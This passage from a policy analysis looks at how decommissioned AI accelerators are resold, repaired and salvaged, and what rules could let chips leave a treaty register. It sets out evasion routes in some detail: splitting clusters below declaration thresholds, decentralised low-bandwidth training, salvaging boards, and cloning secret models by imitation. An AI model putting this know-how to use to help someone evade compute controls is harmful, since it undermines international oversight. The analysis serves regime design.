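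But rents for newer chips have risen too. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another index, from Silicon Data, shows a smaller rise in B200 rents, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, according to ixbt.com's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). If Andreessen Horowitz's figures are right, replacing older chips became more profitable during 2026 for anyone who could get the new ones.

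The iNews24 report attributes the demand for H100s to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Old accelerators stayed in service partly because replacements were scarce, so owners may retire them sooner once the shortage ends. Crowded sites could then release many working chips at once. Owners with spare power would still have reason to run them, since H100s rented in September for about eight times Zeoli's figure for the cost of running an A100.

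### How much of the world's stock is old

The amount of computing power in old chips depends mostly on how fast the industry has grown. Suppose the total capacity shipped to date grows g-fold every year. Then the total *a* years ago was g^(−a) of today's, and everything in that earlier total is now at least *a* years old. So

share of capacity older than *a* years = g^(−a)

If total capacity triples every year, chips more than five years old make up 3^(−5), or about 0.4%, of the total, and chips less than two years old make up 89%. The formula assumes steady growth and counts every chip ever shipped, including any that have since broken.

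Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty uses 16-bit speed, but this usually makes little difference. On those figures, chips more than five years old accounted for about 62,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 3,900 clusters of 16, the size at which the draft treaty requires a declared facility.

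The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If g is 2.5, the share older than five years is 1%, or about 154,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's sales provide a rough check on the formula. The company sold $263.5 billion of computing products between February 2022 and October 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. About 4.3% of that came in the first twelve months, from products that were at least two and three-quarter years old by the end of the period. For chips that old, the formula with g at 3 gives 4.9%. The check is rough because the sales figures leave out anything sold before 2022, and because a dollar bought less computing power in the earlier years.

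Old chips make up a larger share of a register's entries than of its computing power, because each is less powerful than a newer chip. If the number of chips grew by half each year, those more than five years old would make up 13% of all the chips ever shipped. Inspectors have to check serial numbers, so their workload depends on old chips' share of the entries.

The total amount of old computing power will also grow quickly. The 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 will all be more than five years old by January 2031. If chips kept failing at the rates seen on Delta, only about 2% to 4% of them would have broken by then.

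## Where retired chips go: resale, repair and salvage

Owners who remove working accelerators have good reason to sell them. Brokers, repairers and recyclers then handle the hardware and keep records for their own purposes. Anyone running a register of chips would have to rely on those records or add their own.

### From the loading dock to the shredder

When a cloud company no longer needs a server with eight A100s for training, it may first move the server to lighter work, such as running finished models. The server keeps its asset tag, the label that identifies it in the company's inventory, and staff record its new location.

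Each accelerator also has its own identifiers. Nvidia prints a serial number on the board, and its monitoring software can read that number from a working unit, along with a second identifier that isn't printed on any label. If the unit won't start, only the printed number can be read.

A company that no longer needs its servers can sell them to a broker, who buys in bulk and resells. The company usually removes its asset tags first. The invoice may list only models and quantities, or it may also give a serial number for each server but not for the accelerators inside.

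A company can also hire a disposal contractor to collect the equipment, wipe it, and resell or scrap it. The contractor's paperwork is mostly about data. Contractors list the serial number of each disk drive and certify that they have wiped or shredded it, because a leak of customer data could bring lawsuits and fines. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so companies have had little reason to demand the same proof for accelerators. Contractors have sometimes sold equipment they had certified as destroyed.

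Refurbishers clean and test what they buy and replace worn parts such as fans. The unit normally keeps its serial number, but the record of its history may be lost. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* relays a 2025 DigiTimes report that some data centres were dismantling idle gaming-class cards, refitting them and selling them as new.

Some buyers break up servers for parts. The server's serial number stays with the case, while the accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and network cards go to different customers. TechRadar's *Mysterious 88-core AMD CPU surfaces on eBay* describes server processors for sale that no recognised distributor had supplied. It infers that a cloud company had retired whole racks, and that someone had probably recovered the memory too.

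Hardware that nobody wants goes to the shredder. Recyclers commonly weigh scrap and sell it by the tonne, so the weight may be the only record unless someone scanned the serial numbers beforehand.

### The market for used accelerators

In October 2026 the American reseller Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks of used servers on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports four servers of eight A100s in each rack. That makes 9,600 accelerators, or about 3,000 H100-equivalents. The seller said the racks came from a large cloud operator and still worked, according to Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*. Core 4 closed the listing on 28 October, saying the goods were no longer available, but Mint found no confirmation of a sale.

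According to *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD, и всего 60 млн* (2026), it is also unclear where the cluster had been located or how long it had run. The public therefore knows neither the previous nor the current owner of these 9,600 accelerators.

The asking price works out at about $6,200 per accelerator, including its share of the servers. By Zeoli's figures for rents and running costs, an A100 in use 70% of the time earns between $3,800 and $7,200 a year. A buyer who paid the full price would recover it in 10 to 20 months, not counting the cost of moving and installing the racks. The longer period is more likely because these A100s have 40 GB of memory, while other versions have 80 GB.

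Tom's Hardware estimates that the A100s alone are worth roughly $24 million. If a rule let chips leave the register only by being destroyed, the owner of a batch this size would lose about that much.

Specialised marketplaces are also appearing. Compute Exchange (2026), which previously traded reserved computing time, opened one for used and refurbished Nvidia GPUs in July. It reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, with demand concentrated on H100s and A100s. But it benefits from making demand look strong, and the requests may not lead to sales.

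Compute Exchange offers buyers a test of each GPU's condition through SiliconMark, which it calls independent. But Compute Exchange's chief executive founded Silicon Data, the company that makes SiliconMark. Such tests could still help a register if the results included serial numbers, because they would show that a particular GPU was working on a particular day.

Chips also reach the market because the law changes. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers were soon discussing deals for thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Mint. Data centres had apparently bought the chips to serve Chinese customers, and one seller cited the rule as its reason for selling.

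Mint names no confirmed buyers. The effect on prices was modest: one index of B300 rents fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19. But the episode means a register may have to track thousands of nearly new chips changing hands within weeks, when inspectors might expect mainly old ones to do so.

Some of those chips could be worth far more to an illegal buyer. A B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on the Financial Times. A reseller who diverted one rack at those prices would gain about $2.2 million.

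### Repair and salvage

The best account of repairs is a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace export-controlled chips in China, so around a dozen small companies repair them instead. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal under Chinese law.

One company in Shenzhen told Reuters that it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. Another said it could repair 200 a month. If both figures are right, the two companies could return up to 8,400 chips a year to service.

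Repair companies trace faults in circuit boards and memory, repair fans and replace broken parts. One company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU, or about $1,400 to $2,800. At September 2026 rental rates, renting out a repaired H100 would recover the higher price in about ten weeks, after running costs. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to repair chips that a register might list as broken.

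An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". That is hard to reconcile with customers paying for hundreds of repairs a month.

Repairers estimate that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, but staff on the Delta supercomputer replaced fewer than 1% of its accelerators a year. The difference may arise because repairers mostly see chips that have failed, and some of the chips in China had run around the clock for years. Even if the repairers' estimate is right for such heavy use, it covers only the time until a repair, and the chip may last well beyond that.

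Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. A register would need a new entry for the replacement and evidence of what happened to the faulty unit.

A unit beyond repair can still supply parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cites another DigiTimes report, from 2025, that companies were stripping used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into systems for running trained models. The article gives no count, so the scale is unknown.

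Suppose that 100 accelerators have failed, 40 because of the package that holds the processor and memory, and 60 because of the circuit board around it. A workshop able to move packages between boards would have 60 good packages and 40 good boards. The number of accelerators it could rebuild is

rebuilt units = min(good packages, good boards) = 40

A register that had removed all 100 as broken would now be missing 40 working accelerators. The failure shares are invented, and a real workshop would probably rebuild fewer because moving such large packages is delicate.

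Salvage also makes the printed serial number less reliable. The number identifies the board, so a rebuilt accelerator may carry one unit's number and contain another unit's processor. An owner could even send the numbered board to be shredded and keep the processor.

### Why the register has to follow each chip

Brokers combine and divide lots. Say a broker buys 1,000 A100s from each of two cloud companies, sells 1,500 to a new data centre and sends 500 to be shredded. A register that counted chips by site would show 2,000 arriving and 2,000 leaving, but not which company's chips were shredded or whether they were the faulty ones. If the broker bought 500 dead A100s elsewhere, shredded those instead and secretly sold 500 working ones, the declared totals would still balance.

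If the register had an entry for each accelerator, inspectors could check the serial numbers of the 500 accelerators against it before anyone shredded the hardware. Repairers would have to report each time they moved a package to another board, or the entries would gradually stop matching the hardware.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires serial numbers but lists them by cluster, which is a poor fit for a warehouse of unplugged accelerators. Shavit's proposed directory, which links each accelerator to its owner, would suit resale better because a broker could be listed like any other owner.

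### What export law requires of resellers

American export controls already apply to later owners. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a foreign country, but not sales between two American companies. Core 4 could therefore have sold its racks to an American buyer without an export licence, unless it knew the buyer meant to export them illegally.

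Sales abroad are harder. The November rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for transferring them within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Transactions for companies with American headquarters can be exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. A Malaysian data centre may therefore need an American licence to sell its old accelerators to another company in Malaysia.

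Another part of the rule applies worldwide. BIS (2026) says this part is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

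For these chips, total processing performance is the rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is 990 × 16, or 15,840, so it takes about 757 of them to reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. An A100's is 312 × 16, or 4,992, so it takes about 2,400 of them, a quarter of the number in the eBay listing.

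This licence requirement can arise long after the first sale if a data centre starts serving such customers, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export. If the first transaction needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that this later use would need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These duties create a paper trail between sellers and buyers, but no central list of chips.

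A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into another product. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that its guidance covers products containing controlled chips as well as the chips themselves. Taking a server apart can change whether a licence is needed, because under BIS's *Part 770*, parts exported for resale need one only if the controls on that particular part require it. High-bandwidth memory has its own category, and the new data centre control does not cover it.

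Under Part 770, exporters should describe scrap equipment in enough detail to identify its control category, but there is no test for when an AI chip becomes scrap. Part 770 does set tests for munitions. Most former munitions count as scrap only after mangling, crushing or cutting has made them "useless beyond the possibility of restoration to their original identity". However, cartridge cases that the armed services have sold as scrap qualify even if they are undamaged. This exception relies on the seller's description, which would be a poor basis for removing a working accelerator from a register.

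The closest export law comes to requiring destruction is in an exception for replacement parts. BIS's *How to use License Exception RPL* says that anyone using the exception must have the replaced parts destroyed abroad or returned. The exception doesn't cover equipment worn out by normal use, and other restrictions may exclude AI chips.

BIS has been lenient about disposal by data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Its May 2026 guidance said that, until further notice, bona fide operators did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of controlled chips because of the guidance (BIS, 2026). The passage sets no conditions on how they dispose of the chips.

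### The case for reuse

Resale makes computing affordable for people who can't buy new hardware. A server with eight A100s would cost about $50,000 at the eBay asking price. That is about a quarter more than the full cost of a single H100 in 2023, but the server has the rated speed of two and a half H100s. It would use nearly twice as much electricity as H100s for the same work, which matters less to a university that runs occasional experiments than to a company that trains models all year.

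Six of these servers total about 15 H100-equivalents, just under the draft treaty's threshold of 16. A regime could therefore leave small research groups alone, as long as nobody bought up their servers and connected them again.

Poorer countries could benefit in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that one rack of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips costs up to $6.5 million and that waiting lists are long. But the November rule requires licences for countries including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, where universities and small companies might want cheaper chips.

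Reuse also delays electronic waste. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that generative AI could produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of it between 2020 and 2030. They found that longer use, reuse and better recycling could cut this by 16% to 86%. Even 5 million tonnes is small compared with the 62 million tonnes that the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* counted for 2022 alone, but the generative AI estimate predates the data centre spending of 2025 and 2026.

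A regime could keep much of this environmental benefit even if it required the processors to be destroyed, though the universities would lose their cheap accelerators. Processors make up a tiny part of a server's weight, and recyclers could still reuse the racks, power supplies, ordinary memory and network cards.

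## What old chips can do in large numbers

An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, but training divides well across many chips, so someone who can't get fast chips can use more slow ones. The size of the training run that a group of chips can complete is

training FLOP = N × P × U × t

N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and t is the running time in seconds.

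### Ten days to the draft treaty's limit

Core 4 listed 9,600 A100s on eBay. Nvidia (2021) rates each at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the batch has a peak of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3,025 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak, it would complete about 10²³ operations a day.

Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak performance, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The table shows how long the batch would take across that range.

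| Size of run (FLOP) | At 30% of peak | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (draft treaty requires approval above this) | 3.1 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty bans runs above this) | 13 days | 10 days | 8 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 52 days | 39 days | 31 days |
| 10²⁵ | 129 days | 97 days | 77 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 258 days | 193 days | 155 days |

The DeepSeek-R1 figure is an estimate that Scher and colleagues quote. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is an estimate from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

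These times assume that one operator has all 9,600 chips working around the clock on one good network. If poor cabling and inexperienced staff held the chips to 10% of peak, the 10²⁴ run would still take only 39 days.

The batch is tiny by the standards of leading developers. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, and Microsoft's largest data centre could do 23 runs of that size every month by December 2025, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Training GPT-4 in the same time on A100s would take about 19,500 of them, or two such batches.

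Older chips use more electricity for the same computing speed. At their rated 400 watts each, the 9,600 A100s draw 3.8 megawatts before cooling. H100s with the same total speed would draw 2.1 megawatts, and B200s 1.3. A whole site for the A100s would need about 7.7 megawatts, on the rule of thumb that a data centre draws twice the rated power of its chips. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of its new Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling and everything else included. About 750 Rubins would match the A100s at 16 bits, so their site would need 1.9 megawatts.

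### Five limits of old hardware

Old chips differ from new ones in more than speed. The V100 figures below come from Epoch AI, *HARP* (a 2025 paper on mixed clusters) and slides hosted by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, ALCF (2021). The other figures come from Nvidia.

| | V100 | A100 (40 GB) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 125 | 312 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations | none | none | 17,500 |
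| 4-bit floating-point operations, in training | none | none | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 40 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 900 | 1,555 | 19,200 |
| Links to neighbouring chips (GB a second) | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |

**Limited memory** slows a training run. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A run's total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.1 terabytes of memory. That is the memory of 28 of these A100s, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. The operator therefore has to split each copy of the model over at least four servers, and the chips spend more time exchanging data.

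The 9,600 A100s do have more memory in total than the 750 Rubins that match their speed, 384 terabytes compared with 216, but the model has to be cut into small pieces to fit on each chip. In Nvidia's test on a recommendation model, an A100 with 80 GB trained three times as fast as one with 40 GB, though Nvidia presumably picked a test that favoured the larger memory.

**Missing number formats** widen the speed gap between old chips and newer ones. A Rubin is 13 times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, but 56 times as fast if the Rubin trains with 8-bit numbers and 112 times as fast with 4-bit numbers while the A100 stays at 16. The A100 is still as fast as it was in 2020, and Lee compares chips at 16 bits because OpenAI trained GPT-4 that way. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent very large and very small numbers, so its users must rescale their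 numbers to keep training stable.

**Slower links** reduce U. The A100s in this batch exchange data with others in the same server at 600 GB a second, a fifth of a Rubin's rate, but each also does far less computing between exchanges. A buyer who got the servers without their switches and cables would have a bigger problem. So would a buyer of the A100 version that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, because Nvidia's fast bridge connects only two of those cards.

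**Failures** become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, work from Google, give the relationship:

time between failures of the cluster = time between interruptions of one chip / number of chips

They assume one interruption per chip per year, which they call aggressive. A run on 9,600 chips would then stop every 55 minutes. At the rate Meta saw when it trained Llama 3, the run would stop about every five hours.

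Failures would slow a training run on 9,600 chips only a little. Douillard and colleagues simulated a much larger cluster, with 150,000 chips and a failure every three and a half minutes. Ordinary training still did useful work 88% of the time, provided it could continue without the failed chips. Their rule of thumb for scaling the results implies about 99% for a cluster of 9,600. If worn chips failed ten times as often, the smaller cluster would stop every five and a half minutes, still less often than in the 150,000-chip simulation. At the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, about nine of the 9,600 chips would be lost for good in 97 days.

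**Electricity** raises the cost and may reveal the site. At Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour to run an A100, running the batch would cost about $0.9 million for 10²⁴ FLOP and $8.9 million for 10²⁵. Either is small compared with the $59.7 million asking price. That bill might deter a developer selling computing time, but probably not a government that wanted a secret model.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the site would draw three-quarters of the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect. Old chips are easier to find than new chips with the same total capacity, as long as they are all in one place.

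### Splitting a run between sites

Ordinary training synchronizes the model's parameters across all the chips after each step, which would be far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Companies that own large sites can lay their own fibre between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a plan for 23 sites on a 4,800 km network and finds that exchanging data would lengthen training by at most 5%. It also reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model split between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Scher and Thiergart point out that a company could split 100,000 H100s this way into 20 sites of 5,000. But long fibre routes need permits, which makes the method awkward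 for anyone hiding chips.

The method that suits scattered old chips is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps, up to about 500. Only then do the sites compare results. In the simplest version, the shared model moves from θ_old to

θ_new = θ_old − η × average over sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

where θ_site is a site's copy after its solo training and η sets how far to move. With η at 1, this just averages the copies, and Douillard found that adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous moves, works much better. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold.

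The price is some loss of efficiency, and the estimates of it disagree. Epoch AI takes from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so that the same result takes 1.5 times as much. Extending that trend gives

extra computing factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

for n sites, or about 6 for 10,000 sites. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. Douillard and colleagues, on the other hand, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups and found no meaningful loss against ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also cites work in which the method improved as models grew and sometimes beat ordinary training. The pessimistic formula may well be too harsh on large models.

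The 9,600 A100s remain dangerous even under the harsh version. Suppose the owner divides them into 200 sites of six servers, each just under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The formula gives a slowdown factor of 2.8, so the run to 10²⁴ would take about 27 days instead of 10. Each site would have enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model and would draw about 38 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

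The connections between sites would be slow for this work. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take nearly five minutes to send over a gigabit line and as long again to receive. The sites would have to train alone for long stretches or send the model in pieces while they train. Douillard and colleagues send it in pieces. According to a secondary account in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), their method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

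The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. All of them exceeded the level at which the draft treaty would require approval, and the biggest was within a factor of two of the level it would ban. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, three-quarters of what the 9,600 A100s would achieve at 40% of peak.

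Epoch AI doubts that such networks will match the leading developers this decade, because they can't gather enough chips. But a network of Templar's size could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about 13 days.

### Mixing old and new chips

Anyone collecting retired chips would probably end up with several types. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) says that many organisations already pool GPUs of different generations because they can't get or afford enough of one kind. The operator has to balance the work between fast and slow chips, fit the AI model onto chips with different amounts of memory, and cope with uneven networks.

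Giving every chip the same amount of work can waste a lot of a mixed cluster's capacity. *HARP* (2025) tested models of 15 to 39 billion parameters on mixed clusters, the largest of which had 32 A100s and 32 V100s. With equal shares, the A100s would have to wait for the V100s, and the cluster would run like 64 V100s, at 8,000 trillion operations a second. Dividing the work in proportion to each chip's speed would raise the total to about 14,000 trillion, so equal shares would waste 43% of the capacity.

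Much of the software research is about automatically finding a good way to divide the work among chips. *ETH* (2026) presents a system that does this, tested on A100s combined with RTX 3090 gaming cards and on three versions of Huawei's Ascend chip. Its cluster for a 13-billion-parameter model had 64 chips. *H2* (2025) covers mixed clusters of more than 1,000 chips.

Chips from different makers can also train models together. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a mixed system trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. Reaching that speed depended on letting the AMD and Nvidia chips exchange data directly instead of through the servers' CPUs.

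The Google team also let the groups run at their own pace. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of one TPU type and four of another (the paper's text and table disagree about which two). The slowest group lagged the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added a further 10% variation in speed. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the system stopped waiting, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, in which the system waits for slower groups only as long as no group sits idle, restored the average to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

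In another experiment, the team added groups of chips partway through a run and later removed them. With up to four times as many chips for part of the run, training took 62% of the original time, and the model was about as good. An evader could therefore start with the chips at hand and add others as they arrived. Douillard and colleagues suggest using the method to "scavenge older chip generations for extra compute".

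These experiments are much smaller than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run in the Google paper, 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Mixing thousands of second-hand chips of uncertain condition would be harder. Still, the measured losses in speed are a few percent to a few tens of percent, and even at half speed the 9,600 A100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks.

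### Running and copying existing models

Old chips are better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. For a single conversation,

tokens a second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

A server with eight of the 40 GB A100s can read 12,440 GB a second from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 140 GB, so the server could produce at most 89 tokens a second for one user, several times faster than people read. It can also answer many users at once, because each reading of the parameters can be used for all of them.

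The 9,600 chips could run 1,200 copies of such a model, one per server. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would need four servers, so the batch could run 300 copies. The copies don't have to communicate with each other, so they could be in different countries on ordinary internet connections, and a failed chip would stop only one copy.

The main drawback of using old chips is cost. Nvidia claims that its Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, and A100s are older still. A company using A100s would struggle to compete on price, but someone who wanted to run a stolen or banned model and had no legal access to newer chips might accept the higher cost.

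Running models can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to generate attempts. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. Scattered old chips could generate attempts while a small cluster of better chips does the training.

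Old chips could also help copy a model whose parameters are secret. A developer can collect another model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of answers takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 4% of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Six A100 servers could finish the training in about 20 hours. The imitation may be much weaker than the original, but the developer avoids most of the cost of training from scratch.

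Scher and colleagues accept that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, and that this would be more invasive. In that case, even a single server of old chips could matter.

### When age is enough

The formula for training can be turned round to give the number of chips that could reach a limit L within a time t:

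N = L / (P × U × t)

For a year at 40% of peak, the numbers are:

| Limit on training (FLOP) | V100s | A100s | Site power with A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 630 | 250 | 0.2 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 6,300 | 2,500 | 2 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 63,000 | 25,000 | 20 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 630,000 | 250,000 | 200 MW |

With a limit of 10²⁷, old chips are nearly harmless because of their age. The 250,000 A100s equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the growth formula put the world's stock of chips more than five years old at 62,000 to 154,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. An evader would therefore need a large part of that stock and a 200-megawatt power supply.

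With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a chip's age hardly matters. Even chips that did about one-fiftieth as much computing per watt as an A100 could reach the limit in a year at a 10-megawatt site. The V100, released in 2017, has two-fifths of an A100's speed. Oak Ridge's 27,700 V100s could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 days, even at 30% of peak speed.

Under such a limit, old chips are harmless only in small numbers, and only as far as training is concerned. Six A100 servers would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though better algorithms would let them train an equally capable model sooner. This protection no longer holds if 200 owners with six servers each can connect them.

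## Possible rules for when a chip may leave the register

A state can end nuclear safeguards on material by consuming it, diluting it, transferring it to another state or making it practicably irrecoverable. Only the last two have sound equivalents for chips.

### The nuclear grounds applied to chips

An accelerator computes as fast after a training run as before it, whereas a reactor uses up uranium by splitting its atoms. Wear is the nearest thing to consumption, and it is slow. An owner who wanted to take a chip off the register because of long use would have to show that it no longer worked, and a repair shop might soon get it working again.

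Dispersal looks more like dilution. If Core 4 sold its 9,600 A100s to hundreds of small buyers, no single buyer would have enough to matter. But recovering diluted uranium takes an industrial plant, whereas someone could gather dispersed chips by buying them, or leave them in place and link them over the internet, which would make the run slower.

Safeguards can also end when nuclear material is put to a non-nuclear use, such as in an alloy, and cannot be recovered. By contrast, a chip used to render films or forecast the weather can return to AI training within hours. Scher and colleagues therefore count any chip that could be configured for AI, whatever its current use.

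Existing proposals for handling transfers would need little change. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that must be updated with the new owner and location for every sale, and they think a regulator could set one up in under a year. The seller should remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms receipt. Otherwise, sellers could report sales that never happened. The draft treaty presumes approval for sales between member states and refusal for sales to anyone else. A country also can't remove its chips from the register by leaving the treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either surrender its larger clusters to approved control abroad or make them permanently inoperable.

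The remaining ground is practicable irrecoverability, which for a chip means destruction. It is the only ground that would permanently remove a chip from every country's register.

### One lot of chips under five rules

The parties to an agreement could still choose a looser rule because it is cheaper to run. The table applies five possible rules to Core 4's lot, which is equivalent to about 3,025 H100s. The ages and speeds are examples.

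| Rule for leaving the register | What happens to the 9,600 A100s | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Five years after the model's launch | All leave in 2025 | The model |
| Slower than a fixed floor | All leave if the floor is half an H100; all stay if it is a quarter | The model |
| Slower than a tenth of the fastest chip | All stay while the B200 is fastest; all leave once Rubin replaces it | The model and the current frontier |
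| In a holding of 16 H100-equivalents or less | All stay if kept together; all leave if split into 192 holdings | Who holds how many, and whether they are connected |
| Certified as destroyed | All stay until someone destroys them | Serial numbers and the destruction itself |

An age limit is the easiest of these rules to administer, and owners could plan around it. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* dates the A100's generation to 2020, so a five-year limit would have released Core 4's lot of A100s from the register a year before it went on sale. Those chips could still have reached the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days. By January 2031, the same rule would release all 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, except any that owners had destroyed.

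An age limit would also release the chips that are hardest to monitor afterwards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the use of older chips among the ways to evade customs monitoring. It adds that chips already in circulation lack built-in tracking, and that a regime relying on such tracking might have to retrofit this "legacy hardware" or phase it out gradually. A phase-out requires keeping old chips on the register until they are gone, whereas an age limit would remove them whether or not they still exist.

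A fixed performance floor at least refers to something that matters. Its weakness is that it judges chips one at a time, so it treats a single A100 and 9,600 of them alike. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, at 40% of peak speed, takes about 80 H100-equivalents. If every chip slower than a fraction *f* of an H100 is off the register, an evader needs roughly

chips needed = 80 / f

If chips slower than half an H100 may leave the register, an evader would need at least 160 of them to match 80 H100s. Lowering the floor to a tenth of an H100 raises that number to 800, and lowering it to about 1% raises it to 8,000. Many gaming cards are faster than 1% of an H100, so with a floor that low the register would have to include them.

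Any register needs some lower bound, at least to exclude phones. Scher and colleagues do not set one for individual chips because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Instead, they add up the capacity of a whole cluster.

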